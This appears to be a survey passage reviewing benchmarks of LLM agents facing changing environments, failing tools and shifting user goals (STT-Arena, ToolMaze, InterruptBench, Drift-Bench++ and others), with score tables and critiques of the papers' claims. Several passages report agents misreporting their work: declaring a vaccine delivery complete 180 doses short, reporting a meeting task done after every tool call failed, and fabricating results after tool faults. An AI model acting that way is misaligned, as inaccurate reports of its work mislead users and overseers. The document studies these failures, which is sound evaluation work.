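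The language model Qwen 3.5 397B generated the tasks, and the insulin example contains mistakes. The user wants the delivery before 8:00, but the clinic doesn't open until 8:00, and the checklist allows delivery until 10:00. Three people reviewed the final tasks, so such errors may be less common in the benchmark itself.

### Nine kinds of conflict

The table lists the kinds of event and shows which ones the models generally handled well or badly. A dash means that Hui and colleagues did not single out that kind.

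| Depends on | Conflict | Example | Models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Window expiry | A hotel booking times out during planning | Well |
| Time | Priority reorder | A flight moves earlier, so the transfers no longer fit | Badly |
| Time | Quota reset | Promotional tickets expire at midnight | – |
| Place | Site mismatch | A reserved vehicle moves to another depot | Well |
| Place | Dependency block | A warehouse lockdown stops all later dispatches | – |
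| Place | Route restriction | New customs rules block a border crossing | Badly |
| Both | Resource shift | Peak demand draws cars away from residential areas | Well |
| Both | Failure cascade | An outage at a hub disrupts stock at regional warehouses | Badly |
| Both | Handoff failure | A medical sample misses its time window because of clock drift | Badly |

Every model did relatively well on resource shifts, which involve both time and place, so events that involve both are not always harder. How far the damage spreads through the plan may matter more. If a vehicle has moved to another depot, the agent can often correct one fact and carry on, but if a hub fails, it has to work out which later deliveries relied on that hub, which is deeper damage in Tewari's terms. The comparison is rough because each kind of event has only 17 to 38 tasks.

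### Scores and impossible tasks

Of the 227 tasks, 197 have a solution. Of these, 71 are easy and need at most one corrective action, while 67 are medium and need a new plan for two or three steps. In the other 59, which are hard, the effects of an event can spread through the whole task. A program checks the final state against a list of conditions for success.

In the other 30 tasks, the event leaves no acceptable way to reach the goal. The agent has to recognise this and tell the user, and a language model judges whether it did both.

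The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.8 | 31.3 | 23.7 | 52.2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9 | 29.9 | 24.3 | 52.2 | 34.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.6 | 30.4 | 21.5 | 52.2 | 33.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.6 | 27.9 | 15.8 | 63.3 | 32.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 35.2 | 23.4 | 15.3 | 41.1 | 27.3 |
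| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.7 | 13.4 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 12.9 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 35.39%, but succeeded on only two more tasks than GPT-5.4. The impossible tasks raise the leading models' overall scores. On the solvable tasks alone, Claude succeeded 32.8% of the time. The two scores are worth viewing separately because an agent that gives up too readily would do well on the impossible tasks and badly on the solvable ones.

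These models date from spring 2026 or earlier. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), published in November, includes newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Its agents work through a series of tasks, and the environment changes partway through. They averaged 10.72 rounds of tool use per task just before a change, 12.70 in the first task it affected, and 11.21 by the fourth. Every model shown except GPT-5.4 became more active. This suggests that the newer models react to changes, but not that they react correctly.

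### The same tasks without the events

Even Claude failed more than half of the easy tasks, which need only one correction. Some of these failures may be unrelated to the event. To measure the events' effect, Hui and colleagues removed the triggers and restored the original conditions for success.

All four models in this comparison did better without the events, and their ranking changed. A model that outperforms others in an unchanging environment therefore won't necessarily outperform them when an event makes its plan unworkable. With only four models, though, the results on a few tasks could change the order.

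Part of the gap may also come from the extra steps an event adds to the task, since each step is another chance to make an ordinary mistake. Giving the agent a task of similar length in which it knows about the closure or outage from the start could separate the two effects.

### More attempts, more reasoning and help from the user

Three models made up to eight attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Repeated attempts helped, but even the best model solved less than half of the tasks. If a model had a 35% chance of solving each task and its attempts were independent, it would solve about 97% of the tasks within eight attempts (1 − 0.65⁸). The models must therefore have failed many of the same tasks on every attempt, either because those tasks were too hard for them or because the tasks were flawed.

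Hui and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the models often fail because they explore too few solutions. That may be true of the tasks that a later attempt solved. Retrying is less useful outside a test, where the agent may already have sent the insulin to a closed clinic and can't start again from the original state.

Claude, DeepSeek and GLM scored substantially higher when they reasoned before acting. Qwen scored about the same either way, perhaps because it wrote a detailed summary when its reasoning mode was off.

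Agents can also ask a simulated user for information. In the insulin example, the user knows that one vehicle has a faster cooling unit and that a second receiving bay accepts small packages until noon, but mentions the second bay only if the agent asks. All the models did worse without a simulated user, and the agents often got stuck in loops. If the comparison included the impossible tasks, they may explain some of the drop, because an agent passes them only by telling the user that there is no solution.

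### Three ways agents fail

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found three recurring mistakes. They illustrate each with a trace but do not report how often each occurs.

Agents often keep acting on an outdated state. In the example, an agent has to start irrigating a field at 07:00 through three valves. It assumes that an irrigation schedule exists and looks for one called "SCHED_C", but the tool returns no such schedule. The agent guesses more than 20 other names with the same result, then starts changing the valves without checking the state of the field again. It never considers creating a schedule. The agents' general instructions already included a preference for reading the environment before changing it, so that advice alone was not enough to prevent the mistake.

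Nothing in this trace shows that the schedule ever existed, so it is a poor example of outdated information. The agent's belief seems to have been false from the start, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's belief in Vending-Bench that its goods had arrived. Rereading the state doesn't help if the agent doesn't accept what it finds.

Agents also misread the cause of a failure. One agent has to book a trip from Shanghai to Paris with a stop in Amsterdam. During the booking, a new rule requires passengers like this one to have a transit visa for Amsterdam, and the booking tool rejects the passenger as "ineligible for this routing". The agent tries three other formats for the passenger and flight numbers. It then checks that the flight still has seats, concludes that the error was temporary and tries again. Finally, it chooses a route through Frankfurt, where the same rule applies. A route through Istanbul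 or Doha would have avoided the problem.

When a step fails, retrying makes sense if the fault is temporary, but not if the rules have changed. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tests whether agents can tell the two apart. When tools both failed at random and changed what they did, completion fell from 93% to 3%. Agents kept acting on their old beliefs or tried every possibility, even when they already had enough information to work out what the tools now did.

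The third mistake is to stop without checking the result. For example, an agent has to deliver 500 vaccine doses to a clinic by 15:00. It reserves them at a northern warehouse, but the cooling system there fails and the doses go into quarantine. The agent correctly turns to an eastern warehouse, finds 320 doses and sends them. The tool reports success, and the agent declares the task complete, 180 doses short, although a southern warehouse had another 200. The agent needed to compare the total sent with the original goal. Checking each action would not have revealed the shortfall, because every action after the cooling failure succeeded.

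### Training on edited runs

Many successful runs contain the same bad habits, such as several blind retries before the step that works. A model trained on these runs may learn the retries too. Hui and colleagues therefore had a language model edit the runs before training on them. The editing model could reorder, delete or rewrite steps. In three stages, it changed the runs so that the agent diagnoses the cause after an event, refreshes its view of the state before continuing, and verifies the result before finishing.

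They trained Qwen3 4B, a small model, on 2,212 edited runs. The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of the original model and a version trained on unedited runs.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | All tasks | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.31 | 9.46 | 2.82 | 10.00 | 10.57 | 7.63 |
| Trained on unedited runs | 28.17 | 16.92 | 11.86 | 47.01 | 23.10 | 32.70 |
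| Trained on edited runs | 26.76 | 17.41 | 13.56 | 61.11 | 25.11 | 15.30 |

Training more than doubled the score, and most of that gain came without the editing. Editing mainly improved efficiency, cutting the average number of tool calls by more than half. It also added 2.01 points to the overall score, almost all of them on the impossible tasks. On the 197 solvable tasks, the score rose only from 19.5% to 19.6%. Training on edited runs therefore helped the agent recognise when to stop, but barely helped it find another way to the goal.

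The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good results as it practised on new tasks. On a solvable task, the reward is the share of success conditions that the final state meets, so meeting three of four conditions earns 0.75. On an impossible task, the reward is 1 if the model recognises the problem and tells the user, and 0 otherwise.

This raised the overall score to 27.17% for the finished model, STT-Agent-4B. It beat six of the nine large open models in the test and none of the five closed ones, the weakest of which scored 31.42%. These results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's abstract, that the model "outperforms frontier LLMs". The wording on the project's code page, Miaow-Lab's *STT-Arena* (2026), is more accurate: "many open-source frontier models". STT-Agent-4B also had an advantage over the other models because its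 training tasks came from the same process as the test tasks.

*StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a later method, trains agents to recover from events without editing their runs. Agents were given long tasks under three conditions: they received the whole goal at the start, received it in stages, or had their environment disturbed by the training software, for example by undoing a change they had already made. The researchers kept a run for training only if the final state contained every required change and no others. An agent that sent 320 doses instead of 500 would fail this check, even if every tool had reported success.

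The same comparison provides a reward for reinforcement learning:

reward = correct changes ÷ (required changes + penalty for unrequested changes)

Suppose a task requires five changes. If the agent makes four correctly and also alters one unrelated field, the reward is 4 ÷ (5 + 1), or 0.67. The penalty for unrelated changes discourages the agent from disrupting something else while it repairs its plan. However, the reinforcement learning used only tasks whose whole goal was stated at the start, so the model learned about disturbances only from examples.

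Fei and colleagues' 4B model scored 91.17% on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service agents. Nothing in τ²-Bench changes unless the agent or the simulated user acts, so the score does not measure how well the model recovers from outside events.

### Changed facts and newly revealed facts

A plan can also fail because of a constraint that existed from the start but that the agent didn't know about. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 307 household tasks, such as removing the wrinkles from a suit. Each task has hidden constraints, some about the home and some about the user. For instance, there may be no iron, or the user may be worried about tools that get very hot. At the middle level of difficulty, a task has about 20 constraints of each type.

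The agent proposes a plan, a simulated user reveals only the constraints it violates, and the agent revises the plan. An attempt fails if the agent runs out of turns or if two plans in a row violate only constraints already revealed. If a plan meets every constraint, three language models must also judge it safe, physically plausible and likely to work.

| Model | Plan met all constraints | Plan was also good enough |
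|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.0% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 29.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at satisfying the constraints, but most of its plans were inadequate in other ways. For example, a plan can avoid every forbidden tool and still fail to remove the wrinkles.

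Forgetting explains only some of the failures. When Liu and colleagues reminded agents of all the revealed constraints at every turn, the share of plans that met them typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points. But the share that were also good enough rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models. Feedback on the quality of the plan raised this second share by about 10 points, but made the agents break constraints they had previously met. As with direct editing of travel itineraries, fixing one part of a plan often damaged another.

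Agents had more trouble with constraints about the user than with constraints about the home. A missing iron rules out one tool, but if the user wants to avoid high heat, that also rules out a steamer and a hairdryer.

The insulin plan in STT-Arena was sound until the clinic changed its hours, whereas the plan to iron the suit in AdaPlanBench would have failed even if the agent had carried it out at once. The household agent can keep everything it has learned and add the new constraint, but the delivery agent has to discard a fact it read earlier, along with any decisions based on it. Checking the clinic's hours again would reveal the change. The household agent has nothing to check, because it discovers a constraint only by proposing a plan that breaks it.

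Mistakes also matter less in AdaPlanBench, since a rejected plan only uses up a turn. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini uncovered the most constraints per turn, perhaps because they tried more varied plans. That approach would be risky if each attempt sent out a vehicle.

### A puzzle with several changes at once

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents in a grid world where some facts are hidden and others change. The agent has to collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only the squares around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. Conditions change every 25 steps, which can make moves less reliable or increase the energy they use. Every 50 steps, the agent jumps to another square. At step 100, its own abilities change, so the same action may fail more often or use more energy.

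The table shows the share of games won, with 50 games for each grid size.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Except for Qwen3, the models changed rank as the grid grew. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that different strategies suit different conditions, but with 50 games, a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. The scores are also weak evidence of how the models handled the change at step 100. Excluding Qwen3, winning games took an average of 23 to 85 steps, depending on the model and the grid, so many had probably ended before the change.

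In a separate test with one kind of disturbance at a time, sudden jumps sometimes helped. GPT-5.2 won almost every game with a jump every 10 steps, perhaps because the jumps kept it from searching the same area repeatedly. Less frequent jumps could hurt it, possibly by interrupting a plan that was working. Each result comes from only five games.

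## ToolMaze: when tools fail or return wrong information

An agent's tools can fail even when nothing else in its environment changes. If a fare search returns an error message, the agent knows it still has no fare. But if the search returns a fare of −€50, or fares to Porto instead of Lisbon, the agent first has to notice the mistake.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests both situations with a benchmark called ToolMaze. Unlike STT-Arena, which changes the wider environment, ToolMaze changes only what the tools return.

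### Tasks with known alternative routes

ToolMaze has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools modelled on real services. Each task is a graph of tool calls, where a link between two calls means the second uses the result of the first. Language models built each graph before writing the user's request, so the researchers could list every valid route through the graph in advance.

A quarter of the tasks have only one valid route. In another quarter, the agent can replace one tool with another tool or several simpler ones. In a further quarter, it can replace one chain of tools with a different chain. The remaining tasks combine several such choices and average six valid routes and 11 tool calls per task.

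Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault. A fault is either explicit (an error message) or implicit (a normal-looking result with wrong contents), and either transient (affecting only the first call) or permanent (affecting every call to that tool). If several tools could do the job, the fault affects the one the agent calls first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck.

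One task asks for a weather alert, which the agent can produce through more than one chain of tools. The table shows the four ways a weather tool could fail, with typical errors from the benchmark.

| Fault | What the tool returns | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | "Service Temporarily Unavailable", then a correct result | Call it again |
| Explicit, permanent | "Tool Permanently Removed" every time | Switch to another chain |
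| Implicit, transient | A temperature of −50 °C in a city, then a correct result | Notice the error and call it again |
| Implicit, permanent | Impossible data every time | Notice the error and switch to another chain |

An agent that sees −50 °C has to call the tool again to find out whether the fault is permanent. If it is, and the task has only one route, the agent should stop and tell the user. In one such task, a model recognised that the data was corrupt but went on to the next step.

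### Success, recovery and cost

Task success is the share of runs in which the agent completes the task, or correctly stops when the task can no longer be completed. The recovery rate is the share of runs in which the agent retried, switched or stopped as it should have, counting only runs in which it encountered the fault. An agent can recover and still fail the task at a later step.

Recovery cost measures wasted tool calls, counted from the first faulty result. For a successful run, it is

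cost = 1 − fewest calls needed ÷ calls made

If the agent needed four more calls and made eight, the cost is 0.5. A failed run costs 1.

The average recovery cost can make a weak model look efficient, because a run counts as 0 if the agent never reached the fault. With implicit permanent faults, Qwen3.5 35B succeeded less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (4.50% vs. 6.00%) but had a lower recovery cost (67.96% vs. 91.75%).

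### Results by type of fault

The table shows the task success rates, in per cent, of five of the nine models. In the columns with faults, the first number is the score with a standard prompt and the second is with a prompt that warned of tool failures.

| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 | 49.00 → 75.50 | 27.00 → 39.50 | 5.75 → 27.75 | 6.00 → 25.25 |
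| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 | 60.00 → 66.25 | 32.50 → 37.00 | 8.00 → 14.75 | 8.50 → 17.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 → 65.25 | 30.00 → 42.50 | 6.75 → 43.25 | 9.00 → 34.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.75 | 68.00 → 71.25 | 34.75 → 46.75 | 12.00 → 25.50 | 9.75 → 19.75 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.50 | 36.50 → 44.25 | 22.75 → 25.25 | 9.50 → 9.25 | 7.25 → 9.00 |

With the standard prompt, Claude's success rate fell from 77.00% to 49.00% when a tool returned an error once, and to 5.75% when a tool returned wrong data once. Calling the tool again would have fixed either fault, so Claude did worse with wrong data mainly because it detected the fault less often.

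Explicit permanent faults are easier to notice than implicit ones, but the agent then has to find another route or stop. The nine models recovered from an average of 38.1% of these faults, compared with 81.4% of explicit transient ones. For implicit faults, the averages were about 28% for transient faults and about 18% for permanent ones.

### Why waiting for an error is not enough

Some agents, such as the web agents with triggered replanning, replan only when an action fails. An implicit fault doesn't trigger replanning in these agents, because the call succeeds and the next action gets the input it needs. The agent may then send a false weather alert without receiving any error message.

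In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents notice each kind of fault. Across six models, agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no added fault, so some of the apparent detections may be due to chance. Reasoning models noticed fewer faults than similar models without reasoning.

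Agents that miss a fault may present invented results as facts. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that this happened in 6% to 26% of runs with faults, because the agent accepted bad data when it first arrived. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that agents usually report a failure honestly if it is explicit in the tool's response.

Real services often return wrong answers without reporting an error. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases. Eleven answered at least one request with a wrong result that looked normal. Some ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, which made one total 691 times too large.

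A wrong total may look plausible, but extra queries can expose it. Suppose there are 90 morning flights and 310 at other times, so a search with no time filter should return 400. If the tool ignores the time filter, the morning search, the other-times search and the unfiltered search all return 400, and the first two results no longer add up to the third.

Agents can detect ToolMaze's implicit faults without such a check, because the researchers prompted the model that wrote them to make each error detectable by common sense alone. In the Lisbon example, however, an outdated fare of €140 would look reasonable, so an agent could do well on ToolMaze and still rely on outdated information.

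### Whether a warning solves the problem

In its warning prompt, ToolMaze tells the agent that tools may fail or return unexpected data, and asks it to consider whether each result makes sense. It also tells the agent that other combinations of tools may work, and that it should stop and report the problem if none does. The standard prompt includes none of this advice.

The warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success with implicit transient faults from 6.75% to 43.25%. In single-route tasks with implicit permanent faults, where the right response is to stop, its success rose from 5% to 54%. Both prompts tell the agent to complete every part of the task, but only the warning prompt says when to stop. Some of the failures without the warning may therefore have come more from the instructions than from an inability to spot bad data.

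Permission to stop can also make an agent less likely to recover when another chain of tools is available. With the warning, GPT-5.5 recovered from 85.7% of explicit permanent faults in single-route tasks. In tasks where it could have switched to another chain, it recovered from 5.2% of these faults, compared with 11.1% without the warning.

For implicit transient faults, the warning prompt restored 36.5 of the 64.5 points that Gemini had lost and 22 of the 71.25 that Claude had lost, but none of MiniMax's loss. ToolMaze's abstract calls recovery a bottleneck "unaddressed by model scaling or prompting", but these results contradict the claim about prompting, and the paper itself later describes the warning as a partial remedy. ToolMaze used the warning only in runs with faults, so it did not measure whether the warning makes agents distrust good data.

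Agents may also need to know what to do after they notice a fault. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested four models, including Qwen 3.7 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on some of ToolMaze's harder tasks with implicit faults. The models completed 10.9% of these tasks with the warning prompt, and 28.1% when a program flagged suspicious results and listed other tools to try. In a separate test, flagging the results without listing other tools did not help.

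Even a specific warning may have little effect. In one of Dip and colleagues' tests, agents had to use a faulty tool to count records. The table shows how often seven open models reported a wrong count.

| Safeguard | Wrong counts reported |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0% |
| Warning that the count failed a check | 70.1% |
| Warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Scaffold withholds the count | 1.7% |

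Withholding the count prevented errors but rarely led to the right answer. Correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the agents usually reported that they could not determine the count. The warning worked much better with GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting its wrong counts from 89.4% to 11.3%, but its accuracy on tasks without faults also fell, from 98.6% to 77.8%.

Training can also make agents more robust to tool failures. In customer-service tasks, *Bench2Robust* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved robustness by 6.3 percentage points, recovery instructions improved it by 16.8, and the two together improved it by 20.7.

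### What "3.66 times slower" measures

Zhu and colleagues also report that fault tolerance improves 3.66 times more slowly with model scale than ordinary task completion does. Across six open models, a tenfold increase in parameters went with a 17.85-point rise in success without faults and a 4.88-point rise in the recovery rate. These figures compare models of different sizes and do not measure progress over time.

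The models came from several companies and differed in much more than size. The closest comparison is between the two Qwen3.5 models, which have 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. With the standard prompt, they scored 41.5% and 42.0% without faults, and their average recovery rates were 29.5% and 29.6%. The larger model was hardly better on either measure, so the 3.66 figure may mostly reflect other differences between the models.

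### Finding a backup plan

Recovery can be hard even when the error message is clear. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 830 database questions and 4,450 functions. The agent has to search for suitable functions, whose names don't indicate what they do.

Every question has at least two solutions that use different functions. For example, to list the employees who report to a manager, the agent can use one function that takes the manager's first name, or it can use one function to find the manager's ID and another to list the employees under that ID. The test disables the first correct function the agent tries and prompts it to try a different one, but always leaves another solution available.

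| Model | Accuracy without failures | Accuracy with failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues removed the search and gave Qwen only the three functions it needed, disabling one barely reduced its accuracy. The agents therefore struggled mainly to find an alternative among thousands of functions, although they also did worse when choosing from a list of 81.

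When the researchers removed every solution, Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen tended to keep trying until it ran out of turns. These models are old by 2026 standards, and Wang and colleagues did not test reasoning models in detail.

### When the working tools change during a session

An agent that has used one tool successfully for a while may keep using it after it stops working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning.

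In the main version, the agent spends 90 turns arranging meetings. It has 15 tools for finding a meeting time, which do the same job under different names and are split into three groups of five. Only one group works at a time, and tools in the other two always fail. The working group changes after turn 15 and may change again after turns 40 and 65. At turns 40 and 65, the test copies the session and continues each copy with a different working group, which isolates the effect of the change.

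The table shows the share of turns in which the agent completed the task after turn 40, averaged over 16 runs.

| Model | Same group still works | Earlier group works again | New group works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four models did worst when they had to switch to a group that had never worked before. GPT-5.5 did best in this case because it kept trying several groups, but only 25% of its calls went to the one that worked. DeepSeek tended to stick with a single group. In one run, it started with the first group and didn't switch after either change. It wrote that its calls had "All failed", then took a meeting time from a different kind of tool, drafted the email and reported the task as done.

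Ye also scored how well agents focused on the working group by multiplying together the shares of calls that went to it after each change. If 80% of the calls went to the working group after one change and 50% after the next, the score would be 0.4. A low score can mean that the agent was cautious, as with GPT-5.5, or that it was stuck.

Telling agents that a failed tool was temporarily unavailable barely changed this score for GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, though Ye tried this in only a few runs. Directly instructing agents to reuse the tool that had last succeeded, and to switch groups as soon as it failed, raised GPT-5.5's average score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. Gemini's score rose only from 0.25 to 0.32 and MiMo's from 0.13 to 0.15.

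The instruction suits this test because a single failure means the whole group has stopped working. With ToolMaze's transient faults, the same instruction would make an agent abandon a tool that would have worked on the next call.

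## InterruptBench: when the user changes the task midway

An agent with working tools and accurate information can still do the wrong thing if the user changes the request. It has to combine the new message with the original request, work out which parts of its plan still apply, and deal with anything it has already done.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how web agents handle such messages. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, uses the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks on which Erdogan and colleagues tested Plan-and-Act. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three flawed versions of the first request, each with a later message correcting it. Together, the request and the correction mean the same as the original task, so the original answer key still applies.

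### Three kinds of interruption

An addition supplies a missing detail, a revision corrects a wrong one, and a retraction removes an unnecessary one. The table illustrates each with the Lisbon trip.

| Interruption | First request | Later message | What the agent should keep | What it should change or drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | A room near the venue | "It needs to include breakfast" | The dates and the location | The chosen room, if it has no breakfast |
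| Revision | A flight on the 12th | "Sorry, I meant the 13th" | The destination and the wish for a low fare | The date, and every fare found for the 12th |
| Retraction | A direct flight | "A stop is fine after all" | The date | The "direct only" filter |

After a retraction, the agent also has to search again, because the best flight may be one it excluded earlier. IntentFlux, another benchmark, examines how withdrawn instructions can still affect the result.

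Zou and colleagues give an example of an addition. The user asked how walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University compare, and the agent requested directions from downtown Pittsburgh. The user then added that the trip starts at Randyland, elsewhere in the city. In a failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong route. In a successful run, it changed the starting point and requested new directions before answering. The agent had to update the website as well as understand the message, because the form still contained the old starting point.

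### How quickly agents adapt

The researchers first let each agent finish the flawed request. They then replayed the first 60% of its actions, inserted the user's message and let the agent continue.

When the user added to the task midway, agents that had not adapted within 10 actions of the message seldom did so later. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from about 40% to 44% over the same span, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from about 33% to 38%.

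For comparison, Zou and colleagues used the corrected request to grade runs in which the agent never received the message. The table shows the share of tasks solved without and with the message, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
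| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |

Runs that missed a revision almost always failed because the agent was looking for the wrong date or product. Runs that missed a retraction succeeded surprisingly often. The researchers intended every message to be essential, but these results suggest many of the extra details did not affect the graded answer.

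The table shows how much the message helped, but not how much harm the interruption did. Measuring that harm would also require runs in which the agents got the full, correct request from the start. Some of the 45% of tasks that Opus failed after an addition may have been too hard for it even without the interruption. All the models in the study date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Extra tokens and lost successes

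Additions made the agents write more, but they took about as many actions as before. Haiku generated an average of 1,699 extra tokens per task (44%), Sonnet 671 (22%) and Opus 138 (8%). The increase was usually largest on tasks the agent failed both with and without the message. Revisions and retractions often reduced token use. Opus used an average of 785 fewer tokens after a revision, perhaps because it spent less time looking for the wrong thing.

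An addition turned a success into a failure on only one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model. In Sonnet's four such cases, the agent took an average of 22 more actions than in the run without the message. Retractions turned success into failure more often, on five to ten tasks.

Zou and colleagues also split the missing information across three messages, mixing the three types. The table shows the share of tasks solved as more messages arrived.

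| Model | No messages | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.5% | 21.2% | 36.4% | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.2% | 15.2% | 33.3% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 13.9% |

The scores rise because each message supplies information the agent needs, so the rise does not show that interruptions themselves help. A more useful comparison is between Opus's 41.8% after three messages and its 52% to 55% after one, which suggests that it had difficulty combining several corrections. The paper interprets DeepSeek's drop after the third message as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the drop amounts to one task.

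The timing of a single interruption had no consistent effect. Opus solved 47% of tasks when interrupted a fifth of the way through and 57% when interrupted four fifths of the way through, while Sonnet's score fell from 47% to 42%. The paper concludes that smaller models cope worse with late interruptions. That conclusion is doubtful because the paper reports identical results for Haiku and DeepSeek at three of the four interruption points, which looks like a copying error.

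InterruptBench's main limitation is that its interruptions never invalidate progress the agent has already made. An agent may have to correct a form, but it never has to cancel an order it placed for the wrong product. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how well agents can undo their work.

### Goals that shift after the agent has acted

In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) let the goal change after a write action. Their benchmark, Drift-Bench++, appeared in September 2026 and uses the simulated shop WebShop and the retail and airline tasks from τ²-Bench.

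The user's first request contains a deliberate flaw, such as a missing price limit. The user's goal may then change unannounced, so the agent learns of the change only by asking or when the user rejects its work. The user's patience is also limited, with a standard allowance of 10 points. Each question uses 2 points and each rejected proposal uses 4, so the allowance covers five questions, or one question and two rejections.

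The user's goal can shift when their patience falls to a set level, or when a question from the agent prompts them to reconsider. If a shift is due when the agent submits its work, the goal changes just before grading. The agent could not have known about this change, so it should be judged by whether it recovers after its work is rejected.

In WebShop, the goal cannot change after a purchase, but in the retail and airline tasks it can change after any write action. Some of these actions can't be undone, so Zhang and colleagues check whether the agent has taken the actions that the new goal requires, without demanding that the final state match exactly. As a result, the benchmark does not fully test whether agents undo what they did for the old goal. In the Lisbon example, an agent that bought tickets for both the 12th and the 13th could pass, unless cancelling the first ticket was one of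 the required actions.

In one airline run, the simulated user asks for business-class seats on an existing reservation and says to change it, not cancel it. The agent upgrades the reservation and charges $1,072. This appears to meet the request, but it fails because the benchmark's answer key also requires a cancellation. The simulated user then reverses the earlier instruction and asks for a cancellation. The agent cancels the reservation and makes a new business-class booking for the same flights, which passes.

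### Measuring outdated goals

An agent may fail after a shift because it is still pursuing the old goal, or because it made an ordinary mistake. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues take each failed run in which a shift changed the correct answer and regrade the final submission against the goal before the last such shift. Staleness is the share of these failures that would have passed under the old goal.

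They compared several agents that handled questions differently. The simplest never asked any, and another asked whenever it was unsure. A third kept a record of the user's requirements, revised it when new information arrived, and checked each proposal against it. It also noted which kinds of question had been useful in earlier conversations. The table shows the agents' scores with DeepSeek V4 Pro, first without shifts and then with them.

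| Agent | WebShop | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 61.6 → 52.5 | 73.4 → 49.9 | 56.9 → 46.6 |
| Asks when unsure | 62.5 → 54.8 | 86.9 → 67.6 | 62.5 → 55.3 |
| Keeps a record and checks it | 62.7 → 58.0 | 86.4 → 71.4 | 63.1 → 59.5 |

Goal changes lowered every score, with the largest drop in retail. The record-keeping agent was hardly better than the one that simply asked when unsure if the goal stayed the same, but it led by about three to four points in each setting when the goal changed. Keeping a revisable record therefore seems to help mainly when the goal changes, although the airline scores varied by several points between runs.

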